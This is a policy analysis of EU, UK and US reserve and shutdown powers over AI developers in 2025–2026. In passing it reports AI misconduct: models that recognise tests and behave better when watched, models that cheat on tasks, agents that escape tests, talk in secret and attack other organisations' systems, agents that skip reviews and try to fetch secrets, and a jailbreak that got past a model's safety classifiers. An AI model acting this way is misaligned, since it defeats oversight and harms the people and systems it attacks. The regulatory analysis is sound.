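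The drafters missed the May date by ten weeks, publishing the code on 10 July. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) reported that the Commission and the member states would assess it in the coming weeks. On 1 August, one day before the August deadline, the Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The code contains twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

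The Commission had a stake in its own assessment of the code. The AI Office had organised the drafting, and under the Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office and the Commission count as the same body. If the Commission had found the code inadequate, providers' duties would have begun the next day without any agreed way to meet them, and its own staff would have had to write the replacement. This doesn't show that the assessment was wrong, but a failure test is less reliable when the body that applies it would also have to remedy the failure.

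Most of the leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter cannot use the code to show that it complies with the duties the chapter covers. The duties still apply, so Meta has to show by other means that it complies with all of them, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright.

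### Whether the reserve power helped

It is hard to tell whether the prospect of common rules helped to produce the code. The drafters missed the Act's May deadline, which had no legal consequence, but met the August deadline, after which the Commission could have written the rules itself. One would expect this if the Commission's power had motivated them, but providers' duties also began on 2 August, so companies needed to know how to comply by then regardless.

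A later code suggests that the start of the duties may have mattered more. The Act also requires developers to mark AI-generated content, and a separate code explains how. Article 50(7) lets the Commission write common rules if it finds that code inadequate, but sets no deadline for finishing the code. Even so, Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reported on 30 July 2026 that the Commission and the Board had approved the code, three days before the marking duties began. Apparently a code can be ready just in time without a reserve power tied to a deadline. But two codes are too few to settle the question, and the Commission could still have replaced a poor marking code with common rules.

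The reserve power is an even weaker explanation for why companies signed the code. The failure test in Article 56(9) depends on whether a code exists and is adequate, not on how many companies have signed it. Meta's refusal to sign therefore did not make common rules more likely, either for Meta or for its rivals. The promise of simpler supervision gave the companies that signed a more direct reason to do so.

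Independent experts appointed by the AI Office, not the companies, wrote the code, and companies, researchers and civil society groups commented on the drafts. The reserve power could still have made companies more willing to accept the code, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the final version "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog.

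Better evidence would have to come from the drafting records. If companies dropped objections as August approached and cited the common rules, the Commission's power to impose those rules probably mattered. Whether the Commission had drafted any rules also matters, because a company that knew in June that no draft existed had little to fear in August. Even a finished draft would have put pressure on companies only if they liked it less than the code. If the Commission had planned to copy the experts' text into an implementing act, companies would mainly have lost the freedom not to sign.

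### If an adequate code stops working

Suppose that in 2028 models routinely recognise the tests the code recommends and behave better during them. Signatories keep every commitment, but the results are no longer good evidence of how the models behave outside the tests. Can the Commission still impose common rules?

The wording of Article 56(9) suggests that the Commission can replace a code even after its adoption. The date of 2 August 2025 applies to finishing the code, while the condition about inadequacy has its own "if" and no date. A company could argue that the paragraph was a timetable for launching the code, and that the Commission's power lapsed once the code was adopted. The Commission's position is stronger, because the Act also requires it to keep monitoring codes after their adoption, which would have little point if it could never replace them.

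What counts as inadequate is less clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, rewrote Article 56(6), which governs the assessment, but left Article 56(9) unchanged. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and must publish its assessment of the code's adequacy. It must separately monitor whether the code is achieving its objectives. The code in the example still covers testing but no longer achieves anything. The Commission could argue that useless tests do not cover a duty to evaluate. A company that opposed common rules would answer that a code can cover a subject even if it does so badly. The rule would have been clearer if it had made poor results a ground for replacing the code.

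The Commission can also encourage the drafters to revise the code, although a signatory might not accept the new version, and it can enforce the Act against individual providers. But it can no longer give a code "general validity" across the EU, because the Omnibus removed that power from Article 56(6). Lawmakers reasoned in the recitals that codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval. Even before the change, it was doubtful whether general validity would have bound a company that had refused to sign. Now the Commission clearly cannot extend a good code to a company that stays out, which is rather odd because it can replace a bad code with rules that bind everyone.

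France had opposed this change. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), it argued that implementing acts give member states a direct say, through a committee vote, in decisions whose costs they mostly bear. Under the new procedure, the Board still gives an opinion on a code, but no committee can block the Commission's assessment.

Article 56(9) also sets no conditions under which the Commission must withdraw common rules it has imposed, even if the industry later agrees a better code.

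### Common specifications

Much of European product law relies on harmonised standards. The Commission asks a European standards body to turn a legal requirement into technical instructions. Products that follow the standard have a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must treat them as lawful unless they can show otherwise. The AI Act uses this system for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and allows it for general-purpose models. If the standards bodies fail to produce a suitable standard, the Commission can write "common specifications", which have the same legal effect.

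The European Commission's *Article 41* sets out the conditions, all of which must hold:

- The Commission has asked one or more European standards bodies to draft a harmonised standard.
- The request has failed in at least one of four ways: no body accepted it, the standard missed its deadline, the standard does too little about fundamental rights, or it does not comply with the request.
- The EU's Official Journal has published no reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirements, and nobody expects it to do so within a reasonable period.

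Before preparing a draft, the Commission must also tell the EU's standing committee on standards that it considers the conditions met. While drafting, it must consult the advisory forum, which includes industry, small firms, academics and civil society. The three European standards bodies, whose failure triggered the power, have permanent seats on the forum. A committee of member states then votes on the draft. The article does not require a cost-benefit analysis.

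This test for failure is much more precise than the one for codes, but a slow standards body can use its last condition to avoid common specifications. The body can keep arguing that a reference will appear within a reasonable period, because Article 41 does not say how long that is. A recital reproduced by Springlex adds that the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay before it turns to common specifications. That is fair to the engineers, but almost any AI standard is technically complex, so complexity could be used to excuse most delays.

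A provider may ignore the common specifications if it can justify another solution that is at least as good, but many will prefer to follow them because proving equivalence takes work. Following them can also spare some manufacturers an assessment by an outside body. Where sectoral law lets manufacturers check their own products if they have applied harmonised standards, the AI Act allows this only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of its high-risk requirements.

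Article 41 also requires the Commission to repeal common specifications when the Official Journal publishes a reference to a harmonised standard, if they cover the same requirements. This gives standards bodies a reason to continue their work after missing a deadline, but it may be expensive for companies. A firm that has spent a year building its product around the specifications loses its presumption of conformity when they are repealed, and must then adopt the new standard or prove compliance another way.

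The Omnibus did not amend Article 41. That article also covers the duties for general-purpose models, so the Commission could in principle use it to replace a failing code of practice. But the Commission would first have to request a standard and wait for that request to fail, so Article 56(9) would nearly always be quicker.

### The conditional start that lawmakers dropped

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. By late 2025, the standards for these rules were behind schedule. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, says such delays usually cause uncertainty and higher compliance costs, and notes that EU lawmakers have put common specifications into several laws as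 a remedy. The Omnibus recitals list common specifications for AI, along with standards and guidance, among the things that had not arrived in time.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), to start applying the rules after it had decided that enough standards, common specifications or guidelines were available. The rules would apply six months after the decision for Annex III uses and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*. If no decision came, they would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

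Article 41 lets the Commission step in when the standards bodies have failed, whereas the proposal would have delayed the legal duties themselves until those bodies succeeded or the final dates arrived.

Within three months the Council's presidency replaced the mechanism with fixed dates, and member states welcomed the change. According to the Council of the EU, Denmark agreed with "definitive deadlines", and Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. The final law kept the Commission's two cut-off dates and dropped the option to start earlier.

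For example, suppose a company that sells recruitment software needs twelve months to comply. With a fixed date of 2 December 2027, it can start work on 2 December 2026. Under the conditional plan, a decision on 1 January 2027 would have brought the rules into force on 1 July 2027. The company would have had to start in July 2026, before it knew the date and possibly before it could read the standards. If it had waited for the decision, it would have complied six months late. If it had started in July and the decision had never come, it would have spent the money five months earlier than necessary and might have had to redo some of the work.

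The Commission's conditional plan had another weakness. Engineers from the companies that the rules will bind help write the standards, and each month of delay could have postponed their employers' duties, up to the final date. A fixed date gives these companies a reason to finish the standards, since the rules will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

Fixed dates also have drawbacks. In the example, job applicants get the Act's protection five months later than they would have under the conditional plan. The standards may also not be ready by December 2027, which would leave companies with a deadline but unsure how to comply. Under a recital, the Commission is supposed to have supporting measures in place "in due time", but it faces no sanction if it doesn't. Denmark had wanted guidance at least six months before the rules apply. The final law gives the Commission until 2 September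 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring products after sale, three months before the Annex III rules begin.

Nobody seems to have compared these costs in advance. The European Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, saying that its amendments were technical and left no policy options that it could "meaningfully" test and compare. But it could have compared a conditional start date with a fixed one, and the Council replaced the first with the second almost immediately. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million. A separate estimate of the cost of an uncertain start date would have made that figure more useful.

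The legislative process also created some uncertainty, because for eight months cautious companies had to prepare for a deadline that they expected lawmakers to move. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted its final position on 16 June 2026. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have applied.

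Some conditional rules are easier to plan for. A developer that faces a compulsory evaluation only if it refuses voluntary testing can avoid it by cooperating, but a maker of recruitment software has almost no influence over when a standards committee finishes its work. Longer notice would have helped, but it would have left little time for a decision to bring the rules forward. With twelve months' notice for Annex III uses, that decision would have had to come before 2 December 2026, barely four months after the Omnibus took effect.

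## Britain's voluntary testing and proposed reserve powers

The EU's reserve powers over AI developers are already law, while Britain has relied mainly on a promise to legislate if voluntary testing stops working. In 2026 MPs and peers tried to add a power to shut down dangerous AI systems to a cybersecurity bill. The government did not adopt their proposal, but in October it tabled its own clause on investigating AI incidents.

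### The conditions for binding rules

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their most capable models before release. In Britain, a government body now called the AI Security Institute does this testing. No law requires developers to cooperate with it.

In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the Conservative government of the time set out its conditions for going beyond voluntary measures. It would consider binding measures if existing mitigations were no longer adequate and it had identified a targeted way to reduce the risks. It would legislate only if, in addition, existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, it was not confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and it was confident that the new rules would not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

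Those five conditions contain most of the elements of a last-resort trigger. They include a test for whether voluntary measures have failed, a similar test for existing law, and a loose duty to consider costs. The test for voluntary measures is easier to meet than it looks, because a loss of confidence is enough and a single uncooperative developer could cause it. The risk test is vague, since nobody defined "adequate". The conditions limited when ministers could act but did not require them to act, even if all five were met.

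Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that unconditionally promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In August 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if the current framework no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. This single, broad condition replaced the five from 2024. Narayan added that ministers cared more about effective outcomes than about any particular mechanism.

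### Whether anyone could tell that testing had failed

Narayan did not name a threshold, a body to make the finding or a date for a review. Some failures would be obvious, such as a large developer refusing to show the Institute its next model. The arrangement is doing well on access. Narayan said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. But access would not protect people if the Institute's tests missed a danger or a developer ignored its findings.

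The Institute has studied models that "cheat" by breaking the rules of a task. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that, according to this research, more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. If so, testing failures could become harder to notice as they become more dangerous.

That summer, OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which gave the government a chance to apply Narayan's condition. A critic could say that voluntary oversight had plainly failed to protect those organisations. A defender could reply that the Institute examines models before release, and that nobody had asked it to supervise the developers' own experiments. Narayan spoke after both disclosures and still preferred the voluntary approach, so the government evidently did not think the incidents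 met the condition.

Warnings have since increased. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of MPs around the start of December that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The Institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. A minister could still argue that criminals' use of AI does not prove that pre-release testing has failed, and the condition is so loose that an argument of this kind will nearly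 always be available.

The condition would be easy to make testable. Each year the Institute could publish how long before release it received each model, how many serious problems it reported, and how many the developers fixed in time. The government could announce in advance that it would introduce a bill after, for example, two unfixed problems in a year. But developers may be less open with testers whose findings could lead to legislation. Publishing totals without company names would reduce that risk but not remove it, because there are so few developers.

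Even an undisputed failure would only start the legislative process, which can be slow. The government introduced the cyber bill on 12 November 2025, and the Lords were still examining it in committee the following September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). At the start of December 2026, ITPro still called it "upcoming". In the earlier worked example, where harm built up at 50 a month, the government had only eight months to act before waiting became the worse choice.

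Parliament can move much faster. The Coronavirus Act 2020 became law six days after its introduction, but hardly anyone then disputed that there was an emergency. Parliament would probably take longer if it had to debate whether voluntary testing still protects the public.

### Amendment NC12

The Bill updates 2018 regulations that impose cybersecurity duties on services such as energy, health, transport and drinking water, and extends those duties to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a new clause, NC12, that would allow "last-resort powers" over AI. He drafted the clause with a campaign group that wants stricter controls on AI, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru member and one independent sponsored the clause.

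The text, in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), would let regulations give the Secretary of State a power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that it runs, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There is a security or operational compromise of one or more relevant network and information systems, which broadly means the systems behind essential services.
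- The use or operation of an AI system in a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system acted autonomously.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; a significant weakening of Britain's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

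A large enough disruption to a regional hospital network might count as "catastrophic" even if nobody died, but economic damage alone would not. A cyber attack shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep the company and its suppliers going. If an AI system carried out a similar attack, the minister would probably have no power to shut the system down, because car making is not an essential service.

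The definition of an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre is a bigger problem, because it requires that someone has made the system available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the operators of essential services. This excludes a model that only its developer's staff can use, as well as a criminal gang's private system. So the clause would not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test in a British data centre and attacked the power grid, even though the summer's incidents were similar.

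The clause would only partly cover the threats that some supporters cite in its favour. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said it would help if attackers were using British data centres, or if the government believed that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But it would cover the attackers only if they used a widely available model, and the developer only once its system was in wide use and had compromised something. Superintelligence appears in the clause only as a subject for the government's six-monthly reports to Parliament on the possible causes of AI emergencies.

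Sobel's next bill, the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, did address development. ControlAI drafted it, and the MP introduced it in September 2026. According to Mondaq, it would ban systems that can cause serious damage to national security because they are able to subvert or displace human authorities. The ban depends on a system's capabilities, so it could apply before any attack. But it would apply from the outset rather than as a last resort. Private members' bills also rarely become law without government support.

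### Drills, reports and compensation

Regulations made under NC12 would have to require data centres to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment, giving the minister secure channels of communication, and holding regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening.

An order to switch off a large data centre is of little use if nobody on the night shift can verify that it is genuine, or knows which machines a nearby hospital depends on. Drills also make the threat of a shutdown more believable, which matters for a power that ministers may never use. They would cost money at every site where companies train or run AI, and the clause does not include an estimate.

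Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The order would not need Parliament's approval and would not lapse if MPs opposed it. The clause sets no maximum duration. In practice, the shutdown would end when the operator had completed the required fixes, but the clause does not make clear who decides whether they are good enough.

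Regulations could let the minister, or someone the minister designates, close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believe that an operator has committed, or may be about to commit, the offence of breaching the regulations on equipment, drills and similar matters. The operator must receive written reasons, and may ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements or to award compensation. Computer Weekly described this as a right to as much notice as possible of a planned shutdown, but the text requires notice of "the action taken", so the notice comes after the shutdown.

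An operator that obeys a shutdown order gets none of these rights from the clause. It could seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether the minister acted lawfully, but courts seldom award damages in such cases. If the minister shut down the wrong data centre, an operator that had complied at once could have a weaker claim to compensation than one that officials suspected of breaking the rules. The regulations could correct this, and a revised clause should have required them to.

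### A last resort without a failure test

Despite the name, NC12 does not require lesser measures to have failed. Before ordering a shutdown, the minister would not have to ask the operator to disconnect the AI system or consider whether an existing power would be enough. The minister could also choose between closing one AI system and closing the whole data centre, with no duty to prefer the smaller step. If a single system were attacking the water supply from a data centre that also held hospital records and bank servers, the clause would permit the minister to switch off everything.

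Human rights law would fill part of the gap. The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' right to the peaceful enjoyment of their property, so a British court could ask whether a shutdown was proportionate. A minister who closed a whole data centre without considering whether to shut down a single system instead would struggle to show that it was. But the court would probably hear the case after the shutdown, and judges tend to defer to ministers on national security.

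The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has a better test. It allows ministers to make temporary emergency regulations if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, if the regulations are necessary to deal with it, and if the need is urgent. Where existing law already covers the problem, new regulations count as necessary only if relying on that law, or finding out whether it applies, would risk serious delay, or if that law might not be effective enough. The regulations must also be proportionate to the emergency.

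"Might not be effective enough" is a low standard, but it makes ministers consider their other powers before they use this one. The Act is also stricter than NC12 once ministers have used the power. Emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and they expire after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. NC12 also sets a seven-day limit, but only for a report.

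The Act covers much of what NC12 is for. Its definition of an emergency includes threats of serious damage from disruption to energy, water, communications or health services, and emergency regulations can prohibit specified activities. If an AI system were about to disable the power grid, ministers could probably use the Act to make a data centre shut the system down before the attack succeeded. NC12 applies only once a compromise exists.

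The case for NC12 therefore depends mainly on speed and preparation. Under the 2004 Act, officials would have to draft regulations during the attack and then enforce them at a site that had never practised a shutdown. Ministers are also reluctant to use the Act. They did not use it during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they had time to pass new legislation instead.

One sentence could have made NC12 a real last resort by allowing a shutdown only if the operator had refused or been unable to isolate the AI system, or if asking would cause a dangerous delay. The exception for delay matters because an automated attack could do its damage within minutes, but the minister would have to explain afterwards why there was no time to ask the operator. Copying the wording of the 2004 Act alone would not have been enough, because that Act was written to fill gaps in the law and does not address voluntary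 cooperation.

### The Lords and the power over vendors

The Bill left the Commons on 16 June 2026 without NC12. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones took up the idea with an amendment for emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling the powers a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". To do that, they would have to be available earlier than NC12's power, which can be used only after a compromise has happened.

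Other peers wanted to give the voluntary testing a legal basis. Lionel Tarassenko proposed statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, which links the proposal to July's attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged 70,000 messages over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Statutory access would have made the Institute less dependent on developers' goodwill. It would have addressed Narayan's condition more directly than a shutdown power, because the Institute could better judge whether testing works if it could demand evidence.

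The government accepted neither approach at that stage. It had told Parliament that "We regulate only where we must", according to the debate record on Westminster Brief, and it was defending a narrow scope for the cybersecurity rules. But it was also adding strong powers of its own. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) contains government amendments for "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister tell an essential service to stop using a supplier's product.

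These amendments do not mention AI, but their wording is broad enough to include an AI model. The minister could direct a hospital trust or an energy company to restrict, modify, disable or remove another company's goods, services or facilities, wherever in the world that supplier is based. To do so, the minister must believe that their use poses, or could pose, a risk to national security, that the direction is necessary, and that its requirements are proportionate.

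The necessity condition makes this power more of a last resort than NC12, although NC12 is the one called a last resort. A minister who could remove the risk with a software setting would struggle to show that a complete ban was necessary. But the risk test is much weaker than NC12's, because a risk that "could arise" is enough. The test does not require a compromise or a catastrophe, and it does not expressly require reasonable grounds.

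Before giving a direction, the minister would have to consult the customer and the supplier as far as practicable, unless doing so would harm national security. Parliament would have to approve the regulations that set out which organisations could receive directions. In urgent cases ministers could make these without prior approval, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Individual directions would not need a vote. An annual report would include the number of directions ministers had given, changed and revoked, and ministers would normally publish a summary of each direction.

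### The government's clause of October 2026

On 12 October the government announced that it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks to hospitals, utilities and other essential services. It would also look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled a new clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat, and that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow.

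Commentators have described the power very differently. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote that ministers would gain wide freedom to inspect AI companies, run tests there, and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. Jack Miller, technology chief of the AI security firm HelmGuard, gave a narrower account in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC. He described a clause that lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

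The two accounts are compatible if inspections and tests are ways of gathering information after an incident. In that case the powers are broad but the trigger is fairly narrow, because a failure to control an AI agent must already have caused an incident. The government would not have to show, under either account, that the company had refused to help voluntarily. Neither account describes a power to shut anything down, so a minister who discovered a continuing danger would need to rely on another law.

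Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. Many businesses do not know what their AI agents are doing, so a careless one might argue that the clause does not apply to it. A court would probably reject that argument, because an agent that attacks someone is out of control however little it was supervised before. The objection to waiting for an incident is stronger. HelmGuard found its own agents changing colleagues' code, skipping reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. The company's defences stopped the attempt, so there was no incident to investigate. Miller says companies would report such a near miss voluntarily, if at all, even though the government had named near misses as a concern on 12 October.

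The Lords added the clause, and MPs debated the Bill in late November. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and according to Miller, he said he might have to write to her. The obvious example was the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which Miller says is widely seen as the reason for the clause. If the minister hesitated because the agents' attack took place during a test abroad, against a platform that is not a British essential service, the clause may not cover that incident.

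### Scrutiny and impact assessments

Smith's main complaint is that the clause arrived too late for proper scrutiny. The government tabled it at the last main stage for amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs debated it again in November, so Parliament had more time than Smith feared. But Parliament was still voting on a power whose details ministers would settle later through secondary legislation. MPs and peers can usually only accept or reject such legislation as a whole, and they seldom reject it.

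Two Lords committees had raised concerns about ministers' powers in the Bill before the clause existed. The Delegated Powers Committee objected to letting ministers use regulations to change the Act's rules on consulting about codes of practice and putting them before Parliament. The Constitution Committee wanted companies to have a full right of appeal against penalties for breaching national security directions. A tribunal could then replace the minister's decision with its own, whereas a court conducting a judicial review normally considers only whether the decision was lawful.

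The government argues that technology and threats change too quickly for Parliament to write every detail into an Act. A definition of an AI agent from early 2025 might well have been useless by the time of the July attack. That is a good reason to leave technical definitions to regulations, but not the conditions for inspecting a company or the company's right to be heard first.

No general British statute requires a department to show that a measure's benefits exceed its costs. From 2015 the law required governments to set a target for the cost of regulation to business and report on their progress, but Parliament abolished the target in 2023. Departments now follow the Better Regulation Framework, a set of administrative rules. They estimate the effects of significant regulation, and the independent Regulatory Policy Committee reviews their assessments. A court cannot strike down an Act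 for lacking an assessment.

The government published impact assessments for the Bill in November 2025 and May 2026. Both came before the October clause, so neither could estimate what inspections and compulsory tests would cost developers, or what British customers would lose if a developer withdrew its model to avoid them. The later regulations may get their own assessment, but only after Parliament has granted the power.

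Clement-Jones proposed a stronger duty to consult. Before making most regulations or issuing a code of practice, ministers would have had to hold an open consultation of at least eight weeks and invite evidence on likely costs, benefits and practical effects. They could have shortened it in urgent cases if they published their reasons. Before the measure took effect, they would also have had to explain how they had taken the responses into account. This is milder than a cost-benefit duty, since ministers could have gone ahead even if told that a measure's costs would outweigh its benefits. The proposal also exempted national security directions to a single company, so it would not have covered an order to one data centre.

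Some such exemption is unavoidable for a sudden shutdown, because nobody can consult for eight weeks during an attack. But ministers could estimate the cost of equipment, drills and likely disruption when they create the power, and review the estimate after each exercise. They would then have at least a rough figure before they had to decide in a hurry whether to switch off a data centre.

### Models that run abroad

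The hardest problem for any British shutdown power is that most frontier models belong to foreign companies and run mainly in foreign data centres. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. If a minister shut down every British data centre running a dangerous model, copies elsewhere would keep working, and an agent running in Virginia could still attack a hospital in Leeds. A shutdown might even weaken defences against such attacks, because hospitals and banks increasingly need AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

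Sobel and ControlAI reasonably reply that Britain should at least control what happens on its own territory. Miotti argued that the country is not truly sovereign over AI if it "can't pull the plug" during a national security threat within its borders. More of the world's AI may also run in Britain as companies build data centres, and installing shutdown equipment during construction would be cheaper than adding it later.

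Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported emergency powers but said they solved only half the problem. Boost argued that reliance on foreign technology already gives other governments and companies a kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument, since Civo competes with American cloud providers. However, a US order did interrupt access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. That same month, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on digital sovereignty, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

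Britain has more influence over foreign models through their customers. Smith notes that if an energy company uses a model, the model's developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier. A developer with British staff and revenue would then have something to lose by refusing an inspection. A vendor-related direction would not need the developer's cooperation, because it would oblige the hospital or energy company to stop using the model. A direction could remove a model from essential services if it had become unsafe to rely on, but neither power would stop a foreign model from attacking Britain.

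The main risk is that developers respond by offering Britain less. They could keep new models out of the country, where some already arrive later than in America. They could also give the Institute less early access, which depends on their consent. A narrow trigger with clear conditions would probably serve Britain better than a broad one, because developers gain little by volunteering if ministers can inspect them whenever they like.

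## The US order that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everybody. The order lasted 18 days. At the time, MPs were still debating whether to give British ministers a shutdown power. The US government acted without one, relying on a law that Congress designed for goods, software and technical information leaving the country.

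### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

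Within three days, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm this to Congress in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

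At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its older models kept working.

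Over the following two weeks Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### A licence requirement for one company

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually works from a public list of product types, which exporters can check to see whether they need a licence to send a product to a particular country. The list had no entry in force for AI models because the Trump administration had abandoned one that its predecessor wrote for model weights.

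BIS can bypass the list with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. BIS can send one even if the company has broken no rule. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds given in Lutnick's letter. One is a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia will use or obtain an item. The other is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

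Anthropic could apply for licences online and faced criminal and civil penalties if it ignored the letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Although individual licences suit a toolmaker with forty foreign buyers, they are of little use to a company that offers a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, so the requirement was in practice a ban.

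American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from these notice-and-comment duties, and the usual justification is that a warning would let foreign buyers stock up. It also exempts them from the ordinary statute on judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't make the more common argument that a decision was arbitrary or poorly reasoned. That mattered here because many of the order's critics objected to the quality of the evidence.

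The general exemption may not have been enough for the second ground, because the Act requires a separate process before officials identify an emerging technology under that section. Agencies must consult each other, give public notice, and consider how controls would affect the technology's development in the United States and whether controls would limit its spread. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed this process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

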